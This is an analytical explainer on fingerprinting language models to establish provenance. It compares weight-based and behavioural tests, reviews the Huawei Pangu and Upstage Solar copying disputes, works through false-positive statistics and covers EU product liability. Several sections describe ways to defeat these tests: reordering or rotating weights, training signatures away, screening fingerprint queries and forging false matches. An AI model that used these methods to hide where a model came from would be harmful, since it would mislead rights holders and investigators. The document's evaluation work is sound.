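In an MLP block, the input matrix W_in turns the d numbers of x into hidden units, and the output matrix W_out turns the hidden units back into d numbers. Leaving out the nonlinear function between them, the block's product is:

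M = W_out W_in

M is a d × d matrix regardless of how many hidden units the block has. For Llama-style blocks, Thakur and Khoury multiply the down-projection by the up-projection and leave out the gate.

Each hidden unit has one row of W_in and one column of W_out, and M is the sum of the units' contributions. For example, in a block with two dimensions and two hidden units, unit 1 could have the row (2, 1) and the column (−2, 1), and unit 2 the row (0, 1) and the column (1, −3).

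| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1's column times its row | −4, −2 | 2, 1 |
| Unit 2's column times its row | 0, 1 | 0, −3 |
| Product M (the sum) | −4, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Common component | −3, 0 | 0, −3 |
| Remainder R | −1, −1 | 2, 1 |

Reordering the units doesn't change M because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Rescaling a unit doesn't change M either, because the scaling factors cancel. If someone doubles unit 1's row to (4, 2) and halves its column to (−1, 0.5), their product is still the matrix with rows (−4, −2) and (2, 1).

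In all trained residual networks, the numbers on the diagonal of M tend to have the same sign, usually negative, so M on its own is not a clean fingerprint. Thakur and Khoury trained a 24-layer network that developed this pattern, but the pattern never appeared in a version whose blocks did not add their input back. They suggest that it arises because the two matrices jointly learn a correction to the input, but they call this explanation plausible, not proven.

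To remove the common component, they subtract the average of the diagonal from each number on it:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the example, tr(M) is −6 and d is 2, so the average is −3. The remainder R, scaled to a length of one, is the block's centred residual signature. The method computes the cosine between the signatures of every block in one model and every block in the other, pairs the blocks to maximise the sum of their cosines, and averages those cosines. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

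Subtracting the diagonal helps less than the method's name suggests. In a test on small language models with the GPT-2 design, it reduced the average similarity of unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015, but the score separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly with or without the subtraction. Thakur and Khoury's figures imply that the common component makes up only about 2.4% of the squared size of M, roughly the amount of false similarity it creates.

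### Results under disguise

Llama 2-7B scored 0.995 against Meta's own chat version and 0.996 against Vicuna, but only 0.336 against CodeLlama, which Meta trained on about 500 billion further tokens. Even 0.336 is high compared with the scores of seven unrelated models of the same shape, the highest of which was 0.0004, about 800 times lower. With only seven unrelated models, the smallest p-value the method can give is 1/8, or 0.125, even when a suspect scores higher than all of them. An investigator would do better to report the score itself alongside those of the unrelated models.

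Thakur and Khoury then disguised the related models in a benchmark of 52 pairs of small networks. The table gives the AUROC for their method and for plain cosine similarity.

| Disguise | Centred residual signature | Plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reordering hidden units | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Rescaling hidden units | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reordering and rescaling | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Reordering, rescaling and fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.80 |

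The AUROC understates how much reordering weakens plain cosine. Before reordering, the average related pair scored 76 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. Afterwards, the gap was about two. With the centred signature, the gap was 53 both before and after reordering.

Thakur and Khoury found the same result in full-size models when they reordered the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The centred score changed by less than one part in ten million, while the plain cosine fell by between 0.93 and 0.99. The disguised Llama 2 chat model's cosine with its own base was at most 0.007, compared with 0.089 for the unrelated OpenLLaMA, so an investigator using plain cosine would have ranked the real descendant below the unrelated model.

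Re-Basin, an older method that puts the hidden units back in matching order before comparing them, also resists this disguise, keeping an AUROC of 1.00 throughout. It took 388 milliseconds for a pair of small GPT-2 models, compared with 5 milliseconds for the newer centred signature, whose advantage over Re-Basin is therefore speed.

### Where centred signatures stop working

The two models must have the same number of layers and the same internal width. That rules out comparing Llama 3.2-3B or SOLAR with its source model.

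A more serious limit is that someone could rotate the space in which a model represents words. A rotation Q turns M into QMQᵀ, which preserves the sum of the diagonal but changes the individual entries. Thakur and Khoury play down this danger because most models multiply each dimension by its own learned scale, so an arbitrary rotation would change the outputs.

Reordering the dimensions is a special kind of rotation that need not change the outputs. Zhang and colleagues applied it to OPT-1.3B, a language model from Meta, with almost no effect on its outputs. Reordering moves the entries of R to new positions, so the centred score should fall sharply. In the two-dimensional example, swapping the dimensions lowers the score from 1 to −0.86. Thakur and Khoury tested only the reordering of hidden units inside MLP blocks. An investigator should align the dimensions first, as AWM does with the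 embeddings, or use a method that reordering doesn't affect. SELF, Zhang and colleagues' spectral method, gave OPT-1.3B and its reordered copy a distance of 0.005, where any distance below 24 counts as related.

Someone hiding reuse could also train the signature away. Thakur and Khoury tried this on a small network by rewarding it for a low score while penalising changes to its outputs. An independently trained network scored 0.084 against the original. Bringing the altered copy down to that level raised its error by 1.5%, and pushing it reliably lower raised the error by 12%. This result is not very reassuring, because a 1.5% increase is a small loss for escaping detection. It may also not apply to large models. Among the Llama-shaped models, unrelated pairs scored below 0.001, so far more of the signal would have to be suppressed, and nobody has published how much that would degrade a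 model's performance.

### Training and pruning to avoid detection

Long training is expensive, but it can defeat detection methods that reordering cannot. In Tang and colleagues' measurements, HuRef's score against Llama 2 fell to 0.46 for a version trained on a further 13 billion tokens of Chinese, and to below 0.02 for both CodeLlama and Llemma. Plain cosine similarity stayed higher, at 0.93, 0.53 and 0.51 respectively. Someone who combined long training with reordering could therefore defeat both methods.

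Papers disagree about the figures for older methods, so these need care. Zhang and colleagues reprint a plain cosine similarity of 0.0098 for Llemma from an earlier paper, but Tang and colleagues and the developers of GhostSpec both measured 0.51. For WizardMath-7B, one table gives 0.025 and the other gives 0.9996. The earlier paper may have compared matrices that did not line up, and its low figures make newer methods look better.

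Tang and colleagues' method, TrFP, follows how a model's representation of a text changes from layer to layer. It runs 200 short texts through the two models being compared. At each layer it records how far the representation moves relative to its size, how that differs from the previous layer, and how far the representation has moved since the start. All three are lengths, so reordering the representation's dimensions does not change them. CodeLlama and Llemma both scored above 0.999 against Llama 2, and versions of Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 billion parameters scored about 0.88. Unrelated models averaged 0.25.

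The TrFP paper also tested the method against a concealer who knows exactly how it works. The concealer trained Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to do ordinary tasks while resembling their originals as little as possible. The similarity fell towards −1 on the texts used for this training, but stayed above the 0.5 threshold throughout on the owner's private texts. Stronger attempts mostly damaged the models. TrFP's resistance therefore depends on keeping the private texts secret, and an owner who disclosed them in one dispute would need new ones for the next.

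Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on SELF, which uses no texts and so has nothing to keep secret. SELF identifies reuse when the distance between two models' fingerprints is below 24. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B to change its fingerprint, but its distance from the original was still below 17 when its predictions became unacceptably poor. Pruning brought SELF much closer to failure. One public version of Llama 2, pruned to 1.3 billion parameters without further training, had a distance of 23.3. SELF still detected the reuse, but Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing results like this one.

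### Retraining parts or starting afresh

Someone hiding reuse could replace copied blocks with newly trained ones. The second version of the independence test detected all 32 of the blocks that Zhu and colleagues retrained in Vicuna. They ran this experiment because nobody can list every change to a model's weights that keeps its outputs the same. They reason that if some version of a block would evade the test, training from scratch should be about as likely to produce that version as one close to the original. If this conjecture is right, the result is also evidence about other changes that preserve the outputs.

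The experiment was also an easier test than a real attempt at concealment might be. Zhu and colleagues replaced only one block at a time, so a test of the whole model would still have found the relationship. They used random numbers as training inputs, while someone hiding reuse might train on real text with a different aim. They describe their hypothetical adversary as only somewhat strong.

Replacing every block in this way would come close to distillation, which weight tests cannot detect. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment, students trained from fresh weights scored about 0.002 against their teachers, about the same as unrelated models. The students' next word matched the teacher's 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more often than for independently trained models, so this was not a very demanding case of imitation.

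Weight tests work on "distilled" models that started from existing weights. SELF found that three of these, DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen and Llama, were within a distance of 5 from their base models.

### Blocking planted fingerprints

If the investigator can only send queries, the company that runs the service can also hide reuse by interfering with the questions or answers instead of changing the weights. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten planted and passive fingerprinting schemes against such a company. They assumed the company has the model's weights and knows how the scheme works but does not know the secret keys. They also assumed it has no other model of equal quality, since otherwise it would not need this one.

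They measured how many fingerprint queries stopped working and how much of its original accuracy the model kept on four benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, science and factual recall.

| Class of scheme | Schemes tested | Fingerprint queries that failed | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model memorises an exact response | 6 | About 70% to 100%, depending on the scheme and model | About 90% or more |
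| The key is an unnatural string of text | 3 | 100% | Almost all |
| Responses carry a statistical pattern | 1 | 65% | 92% |

The host can notice and suppress memorised responses because the model gives them with unusually high confidence. Training the fingerprint less strongly would make this confidence less noticeable, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase the fingerprint more easily. The investigator can accept looser matches, such as the secret word appearing anywhere in the answer. This recovered many fingerprints after the simplest attack but few after the stronger ones.

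Unnatural keys failed because a host can use a small language model to distinguish them from ordinary questions, then refuse to answer. This screening blocked all of MergePrint's keys with no loss of usefulness. The Perinucleus fingerprints have natural-looking keys, but their memorised responses also failed completely, and the model lost less than 5% of its usefulness.

Nasery and colleagues' abstract overstates their results by describing the bypass as complete for all ten schemes. Their summary table gives failure rates of 94% for one scheme, EditMF, and 65% for the statistical one. Even a high failure rate can leave useful evidence. The statistical scheme counts a response as a match if its p-value is below 0.01, which should happen about once in 100 queries to an unmarked model. If 35 of 100 responses still match, the developer has strong evidence of reuse.

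These attacks also leave the weights unchanged, so if a court or regulator obtained the model's files, the planted response would still be there and every weight test would still work. The results cover only chat models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, without tools or extended reasoning, and they don't cover schemes that need access to weights. The schemes' developers do not seem to have published a reply. For future designs, Nasery and colleagues recommend keys that look like ordinary questions, responses that don't stand out in the model's probabilities, checks that don't depend on exact memorised text, and fingerprints that reveal nothing about one another.

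### Forging a match

An investigator also has to consider that the accuser may be the dishonest party. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes a false claim attack, in which a developer prepares a fingerprint that will also match models other people trained independently, registers it with a trusted third party, and later uses it to claim one of those models as their own. A dated registration stops the accuser from inventing a fingerprint after seeing the target, but not from registering one built to match many models.

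Methods that depend on a choice of inputs are the easiest to abuse. Zhang and colleagues searched for tokens that would increase the HuRef similarity between Llama 2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B. They raised it from 28% to 95% without changing either model, and the two fingerprint images also came to look alike. An accuser should therefore not choose the tokens.

With REEF, the accuser might only need to pick a convenient dataset. Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are unrelated, scored 0.20 on one set of questions and 0.68 on a collection of film-review sentences. Even on the first set, Tang and colleagues found an average score of 0.73 between other unrelated models. At the usual threshold of 0.5, REEF cleared none of their 672 unrelated pairs, and two similar methods cleared 2% and 29%. An innocent developer could therefore fail such a test even if nobody had forged anything.

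Forging a match by changing weights appears harder, at least for SELF. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B to match the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B. The altered model's predictions became useless, yet its distance from Qwen was still about 53, and it remained within about 6 of the original Llama. They tested only one pair of models and one forgery method. Thakur and Khoury, Zhu and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues tested their methods against concealment but not forgery.

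The exact p-value from the independence test does not fully protect an innocent developer either. It assumes that the two sets of weights are independent, but an accuser with access to the other model can edit its own weights to resemble that model's. In the simplest fraud, the accuser fine-tunes the innocent developer's model and claims that the fine-tune came first. Weight tests will then correctly show that the two models are related, but not who copied whom. The best protection is to require that the accuser deposited a hash of its weights with a third party before the accused model became available.

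### Disguised merges and transplanted parts

Almost all published tests of disguised reuse use ordinary descendants of a single model. Studies that include merges or copied parts don't disguise them. Zhang and colleagues found that SELF placed EvoLLM-JP-7B, a Japanese merge, within 2.2 of each of its three parents, but SELF missed another merge in which one parent had a very small share. TrFP gave EvoLLM a score of about 0.8 against each parent.

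Thakur and Khoury tested partial copying more systematically, again without trying to hide it. They built networks with 0, 4, 8, 12 or all 16 blocks from one model and the rest from an unrelated one, and averaged unrelated models in several proportions. Their score rose with the share of copied material, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for both methods. But they counted a network as related only if at least half of it came from the reference model. Under that rule, the example assistant would count as unrelated to the model that supplied V. Real merges also usually combine fine-tunes of one base model, which makes the individual parents harder to identify than in this test.

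One exception is RouteMark, which passed a reordering test on merged image models. That result doesn't apply to merges that average all the weights, because those merges have no router.

If the example assistant's company reordered the hidden units after merging A and B, the weights would no longer line up with the candidates' weights, and fitting the shares by regression would fail. An investigator could try to restore the order by matching each unit to the most similar one in the base. This should work if the merge is as close to its base as most fine-tunes are, but small matching errors might distort the shares, and nobody has measured by how much. V would be easier to handle, because an exact copy should match almost perfectly once its units are back in order.

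## Deciding how strong the evidence is

Two public accusations of copying, against Huawei in July 2025 and against Upstage in January 2026, turned on how high unrelated models score.

### The Pangu correlation

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE as an open model on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community alleged on GitHub that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They computed the standard deviation of the four attention matrices in each layer (query, key, value and output), which measures how widely each matrix's weights are spread. This gives four curves for each model, with one point per layer. The correlations between each Pangu curve and the matching Qwen curve were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927.

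The 92.7% figure is a correlation between two curves, not the share of weights that match, and it does not imply that any weights match. The method reduces each matrix, with its millions of weights, to a single number, so each curve has only 48 points, one for each layer of Qwen2.5-14B. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so the curves contain less information than 48 independent measurements would, and an ordinary p-value for the correlation would exaggerate the evidence.

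Yoon and colleagues provide a baseline by correlating every pair among twelve models. Most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7, the range people usually quote for unrelated models. Within the Qwen family, however, they ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, although developers usually train different sizes of a model separately. If a shared training recipe can produce a correlation of 0.9 without shared weights, then 0.927 is weaker evidence of shared weights than a comparison with 0.7 suggests.

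Other evidence supported the group. Known fine-tunes of Llama and Qwen had nearly the same curves as their base models. So did Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had made from a dense model the way Huawei allegedly made Pangu. The MLP curves of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B matched closely, while those of two Qwen models did not.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhang (2025), in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, quotes the lab acknowledging that some basic components used code from other open-source models, under licence. Reused code can explain a similar architecture but contains no trained weights.

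The group's GitHub page then disappeared. The user sweetsky123 re-uploaded a copy, in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which adds similarities in the attention biases, the normalisation weights and the size of the activations. The group concedes there that one or two overlaps could be coincidence, but argues that Pangu has too many. This argument treats the overlaps as independent, but they all come from the same two models. If Huawei had imitated Qwen's design and training recipe, several of them could have appeared together, so multiplying their individual probabilities is not valid. The group also received messages from people who claimed to work on Pangu, but could not confirm who they were.

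Yoon and colleagues also went beyond their evidence when they suggested that Huawei had fabricated parts of its technical report and that core contributors probably knew of the misconduct. The correlation they found between weights cannot show what the contributors knew.

### Retesting the Pangu statistic

Other researchers have since tested the statistic on models of known origin, and their results seem to conflict. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) report that the statistic detected 99.2% of related pairs on LeaFBench, a public benchmark, at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 94.3% for HuRef and 63.4% for REEF.

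*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reports less favorable results. It compares pairs of models with independent origins against pairs from the same series, such as two sizes of Qwen2.5. The two groups' scores overlapped substantially, even around a cut-off of 0.92. (The paper rescales scores to run from 0 to 1, so its 0.92 may not equal a raw correlation of 0.92.) Fine-tunes of a shared base did score high, as in the earlier tests.

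These results are compatible if the statistic rarely misses a real derivative but also responds to how a developer trains its models. Chen and colleagues' own measure supports this reading. For each matrix, they take the square root of the sum of the squared weights. When the weights average about zero, this is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, so their curves are nearly the same as the Pangu ones, with the MLP matrices added. They found that these curves separate models of the same series from models of different origin, and that the models don't need to share weights for this to work.

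The Pangu correlation therefore justifies further investigation, but it isn't enough to conclude that weights were copied. Because Pangu's weights are public, investigators can run a test that pairs individual units or dimensions, which could distinguish copied weights from an imitated recipe. One such test, Zhang and Goldstein's MDIR, finds the rotation that best aligns two models' embeddings and calculates how likely such a good alignment would be by chance. In a comparison of 25 models, Zhang and Goldstein still classed Pangu Pro MoE as "of unclear origin", and they caution that they did not design MDIR to make direct accusations.

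### The accusation against Upstage

On 30 December 2025, Upstage presented Solar Open 100B, its entry in the South Korean contest that later eliminated Naver. Two days later Ko Seok-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between certain LayerNorm parameters in the two models. LayerNorm parameters are the scaling factors that keep signals inside a model at a steady size.

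Developers usually set these factors to 1 before training, and they mostly stay positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, even though one rises where the other falls. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, is −1.

Upstage responded on 2 January by showing the model's training logs and checkpoints to about 70 invited people from industry and government, at a briefing it streamed on YouTube. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, called the LayerNorm match a statistical illusion. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that Upstage had repeated the comparison using Pearson correlations and found no match.

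The logs and checkpoints were the strongest part of Kim's answer because they concern the whole model. Some of his other arguments were weaker. Digital Today reports that he put LayerNorm at 0.0004% of the model and concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different. The small percentage means only that Ko's figure did not cover the rest of the model. Kim also said that only 41% of the vocabulary was shared, or about 80,000 of Solar's 196,000 tokens. Those tokens make up 53% of GLM's vocabulary of about 150,000. Both percentages are below the 70% that Kim considers typical within a model family, but neither shows where Solar's weights came from.

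Ko apologised on 3 January, explaining that he had gone public before checking further because the model was a matter of national discussion. His company, Sionic AI, then published a better analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It adds two comparisons, one with INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM, and one with Microsoft's independently developed Phi-3.5-MoE. For each pair, the table gives the layer with the highest cosine similarity.

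| Pair | Relationship | Cosine | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Known fine-tune | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Sionic AI also compared every Solar layer with every GLM layer. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for all others, so position hardly mattered. If one model were derived from the other, layers in the same position should be noticeably more similar than the rest.

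This makes it unlikely that Solar is an ordinary fine-tune of GLM. Sionic AI is more cautious, concluding that LayerNorm alone is not enough to decide. The table includes only one known derivative, and heavier training might lower its correlation. Still, one more comparison, with a model nobody suspected, would have exposed the problem before the accusation. Naver's critics, by contrast, had compared the encoder weights themselves.

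### How many false matches to expect

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds safe, but investigators seldom run a test only once. modelDNA, Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner, compares a suspect with up to 37 base models. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.99³⁷ = 0.31

If each comparison has a 1% false-positive rate, a scan that makes 37 independent comparisons has a 31% chance of at least one false match. With the roughly 150 base models in the database that Cisco first released with its own scanner, the chance would be 78%. To keep the overall risk at 1% across 37 comparisons, each one needs a false-positive rate of about 0.027%. Real comparisons are not fully independent, since a database may contain several closely related models, so the 31% is usually somewhat too high. This doesn't change the expected number of false matches,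 which is 0.37 per scan.

False matches matter most when real copies are rare. Suppose a developer searches 1,000 public models for copies of its own, and ten are copies. A test that detects 90% of copies, with a 1% false-positive rate, will find nine of them and wrongly flag about ten other models, so more than half of the flagged models will not be copies. A sensible investigator uses such a test to choose candidates and then checks each one with a different, stricter test.

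The false-positive rate is also uncertain, even after a perfect benchmark result. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no errors in 107 independent trials is (1 − q)¹⁰⁷, which falls to 5% when q is about 2.8%. The result therefore rules out rates above 2.8% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be 1% or 2%. At 2.8%, a scan of 37 models would produce at least one false match about 65% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 trials without an error.

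Even the 2.8% is optimistic, because the 107 pairs reuse the same 13 suspect models and eight candidate parents. One unusual model could cause errors in several pairs, so the pairs provide less evidence than 107 independent trials would.

### How many reference models a p-value needs

An investigator can also rank the suspect's score among those of unrelated reference models. With the seven references in Thakur and Khoury's Llama 2 comparison, the p-value cannot fall below 1/8, because an unrelated suspect would rank first among the eight models one time in eight by chance. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 references, and 0.01 requires at least 99.

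The references have to come from separate training runs. Thakur and Khoury point out that descendants of one model are not independent samples, so ten fine-tunes of the same base add little more than one fine-tune would.

By this standard, the set of background models for Pangu was small. Excluding Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B leaves ten of the twelve models, several of which belong to the Qwen family. Even if all ten counted as independent references, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/11, or about 0.09.

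A score far above every reference score is more persuasive than its rank suggests, because rank doesn't reflect the size of the gap. Using the gap to calculate a smaller p-value requires an assumption about how often unrelated models produce extreme scores. Seven reference models are too few to test that assumption, so the investigator should state it.

### modelDNA's verdicts

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, and they designed modelDNA accordingly. The tool combines four signals into a score from 0 to 1: curves like those in the Pangu dispute, normalisation weights and biases, cosine similarities between sampled weights, and singular values. If it cannot compute a signal, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, which moves the score closer to what unrelated models would get. The tool then gives one of eight verdicts.

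| Verdict | When modelDNA gives it |
|---|---|
| Exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, or same lineage | The best match scores at least 0.90; the verdict depends on how much the weights have changed |
| Likely merge | Bases from two different families both score at least 0.90 |
| Same family, unresolved | The best score is between 0.50 and 0.90, or two bases from one family are within 0.03 of each other |
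| No match | No indexed model matches |
| Insufficient | There is too little usable evidence |

For their benchmark, Bin Adil and Aamir chose 15 models whose parents the publishers had documented. They scored 13 of them and set aside two that the tool could not fully analyse, including SOLAR-10.7B. The true parent ranked first for all 13, with scores of at least 0.9426, and no unrelated pair scored above 0.6596. With only 13 successes, the tool could still miss up to about 21% of related models, by the same calculation as before.

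Bin Adil and Aamir describe the band between 0.50 and 0.90 as empty in this test, but the highest unrelated score, 0.6596, falls inside it. Under the published rules, a suspect whose best match scored 0.6596 would be labeled "same family, unresolved", even if it were unrelated to everything in the database. A company would reasonably object to that label, and "inconclusive" would be more accurate.

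The scores are not reliable as probabilities either. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted them on artificial pairs, and they recommend trusting the rankings and thresholds more than the exact values. An investigator should not report a score of 0.94 as a 94% chance of copying. It is better to use the tool's standard wording, that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" the named model. The tool also prints the background scores. It reports a contradiction only when the supplier has made an explicit claim about the model's origin, so a missing declaration does not count as a false one.

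### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's free scanner, the Model Provenance Kit, combines five signals from the weights: the geometry and lengths of the embeddings, the normalisation weights, the overall size of the weights in each layer, and direct cosines between weights. Two of these resemble the statistics in the Upstage and Pangu disputes, so a high combined score is more convincing when the direct cosines are high too. The kit also compares tokenizers but leaves them out of the score, because unrelated models such as StableLM and Pythia share one.

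Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated model pairs, using a threshold of 0.70, and it misclassified four. All four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding the vocabulary, so they appear to be missed relationships. If so, the kit made no false matches among the 56 unrelated pairs, but that result would still be consistent with a false-positive rate of about 5.2%.

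Before loading any weights, Cisco's kit compares the models' configurations, and Cisco writes that identical architecture specifications are enough to class two models as related. This rule could wrongly link independent models with the same design, such as OpenLLaMA and Llama 2. Cisco reports that the kit correctly separates that pair, but an investigator preparing an accusation should always run the weight comparison and report its result.

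### The Nemotron and Qwen study

Chang and colleagues used this kit and VAIL's behavioural fingerprints to check whether two kinds of evidence agree with NVIDIA's documentation. For each Nemotron model, they found the nearest neighbours in each catalogue (15 in Cisco's, 100 in VAIL's) and counted how many were Qwen models. The table shows the average share of Qwen neighbours for each group of Nemotron models, with the range in brackets.

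| Documented starting weights | Cisco: weights | VAIL: behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Share of Qwen models in the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the groups in the documented order. To test whether this could be luck, Chang and colleagues shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times. This gave p-values of 0.00001 for the weights, the lowest that 100,000 shuffles can produce, and 0.00002 for behaviour. But the test treats every model as a separate case, and many are variants from the same series, so the evidence is weaker than p-values this low would normally indicate.

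The methods give different results for the models that NVIDIA trained from its own weights. These models behave more like Qwen than the average model in the catalogue does, but their weights are no closer to Qwen's than average.

For anyone investigating a single model, the ranges matter as much as the averages. On Cisco's measure, the models with Qwen weights and those with NVIDIA's own weights have the same range, so a Nemotron model with five Qwen models among its 15 neighbours could belong to either group. On VAIL's measure, at least one model with documented Qwen weights had no Qwen neighbours.

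Chang and colleagues think similarity can justify further inquiry, but they do not claim that it proves descent or that Qwen's weights caused the resemblance in behaviour. They did not use the scores to declare any new link, and they decline to infer where the training data came from, whether Alibaba has any continuing control, or whether a model is secure.

All four authors work for Cisco or VAIL, the companies that supplied the two methods. Cisco also sells AI security products, and the study suggests that buyers could combine suppliers' disclosures with technical checks. The results may still be right, but because of this commercial interest, an outside group should repeat the study with models that neither company chose.

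### A finding for the example assistant

A finding can survive a challenge only if the accused company can repeat every step. Suppose an investigator has the example assistant's files and gets the invented results below.

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Material | Hashes of the assistant's files and the exact version of every candidate |
| Candidates | 40 language models with the same architecture, including the base, A, B and C; 20 vision encoders, including V; both lists fixed before testing |
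| Tests | Independence test on all 40 language models; merge fit using the base, A, B and C; rerun of the fitted merge; direct comparison of encoder weights |
| Threshold | A p-value below 0.00025 for each language model, which is 0.01 divided by 40 |
| Language model results | The base, A, B and C all below 10⁻³⁰⁰; fitted shares of 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B and 0 for the others; the rerun merge agrees to within rounding |
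| Encoder results | Every weight identical to V's after conversion to the same number format |
| Background | P-values between 0.03 and 0.98 for the other 36 language models; cosines below 0.02 for the other 19 encoders |
| Error rate | At most a 1% chance of any false match among the 40 language models, if the test's assumptions hold; no established error rate for the merge fit, so the conclusion relies on the rerun |
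| Alternative explanations | C matches because it shares a base with A and B; another company may have made the merge and supplied it |
| Direction | A and B were public, with dated checkpoints, before the assistant's release |

The entry on direction is necessary because the merge equation can be rearranged. If the assistant's language model is 0.6A + 0.4B, then A equals 1.67 times that model minus 0.67 times B. Someone could in principle have computed A from the assistant's language model and B, and only dates or training records can rule this out.

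The investigator could then write: "The language model's weights equal 0.6 of A plus 0.4 of B, up to rounding error, and the vision encoder's weights are identical to V's. Together with the release dates, this shows that the assistant contains a merge of A and B and a copy of V. It does not show who made the merge, or whether the company knew its origin."

If the investigator could only send queries, and the assistant passed the next-word test against A, the wording would have to be much weaker: "The assistant's answers agree with A's more often than with those of ten comparable models. This could be because the assistant descends from A, from A's base model, or from another fine-tune of that base. It could also be because the assistant was trained on A's outputs, or because the two models were trained on similar text."

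## Using provenance in liability and licence disputes

Suppose a user of the example assistant photographs a medicine label marked "0.5 mg". The assistant reads it as "5 mg", and the user takes ten times the right dose and ends up in hospital. An investigator has already shown that the assistant contains a copy of V and a merge of A and B. To win compensation from V's developer, the user has to prove several more facts, most of which weight tests cannot establish.

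### The links in a claim

| Link | What the tests show for the example assistant | What the claimant still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The component was present | V is an exact copy, and the language model is 0.6A + 0.4B | Evidence of who assembled it |
| The component was defective, or its use breached a licence | Nothing | Safety tests of V on its own, or the text of the licence |
| The defect survived modification | V's weights are unchanged; traits of A and B may have weakened in the merge | The same safety tests on the finished assistant |
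| The defect caused the harm | Nothing | The photograph, the assistant's logs and the medical records |

The second and third links require behavioural tests. The user's lawyers could give V two pictures of the label that differ only in the decimal point. If V produces almost the same vectors for both, no language model attached to it could reliably tell them apart, and the fault is in V. If the vectors differ clearly, the fault is more likely to be in the connector, the language model, or software that shrank the photograph before V received it.

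To trace a fault in the language model, the lawyers could put the same question to the base, A, B and the assistant. If only A and the assistant make the error, it probably came from A. If only the assistant makes it, it probably arose in the merge or in something the company added.

In a licence claim, B's developer has to prove that the assistant contains B's weights and that the company's use breached the terms, but not that B was defective or caused an injury.

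### What the Product Liability Directive covers

In the EU, the user would rely on the new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024/2853). It requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

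The directive applies to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under it. The new directive settles this by defining software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. An older version of the assistant would also come under the new rules if the company replaced its language model after that date and the change was substantial, because the result would count as a new product.

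Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination do not qualify on their own. B's developer could not use the directive to enforce a licence.

The company might argue that a wrong dose is information, which the directive excludes from its definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2021, when it held that a newspaper with inaccurate health advice was not a defective product. The user could reply that the assistant's software malfunctioned and that, according to the directive's recitals (its explanatory paragraphs), software can cause damage through its execution. The user seems to have the better argument, because the label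 was correct and the software misread it. A chatbot that repeats a false claim from its training data would be a harder case.

### When a claimant needs provenance

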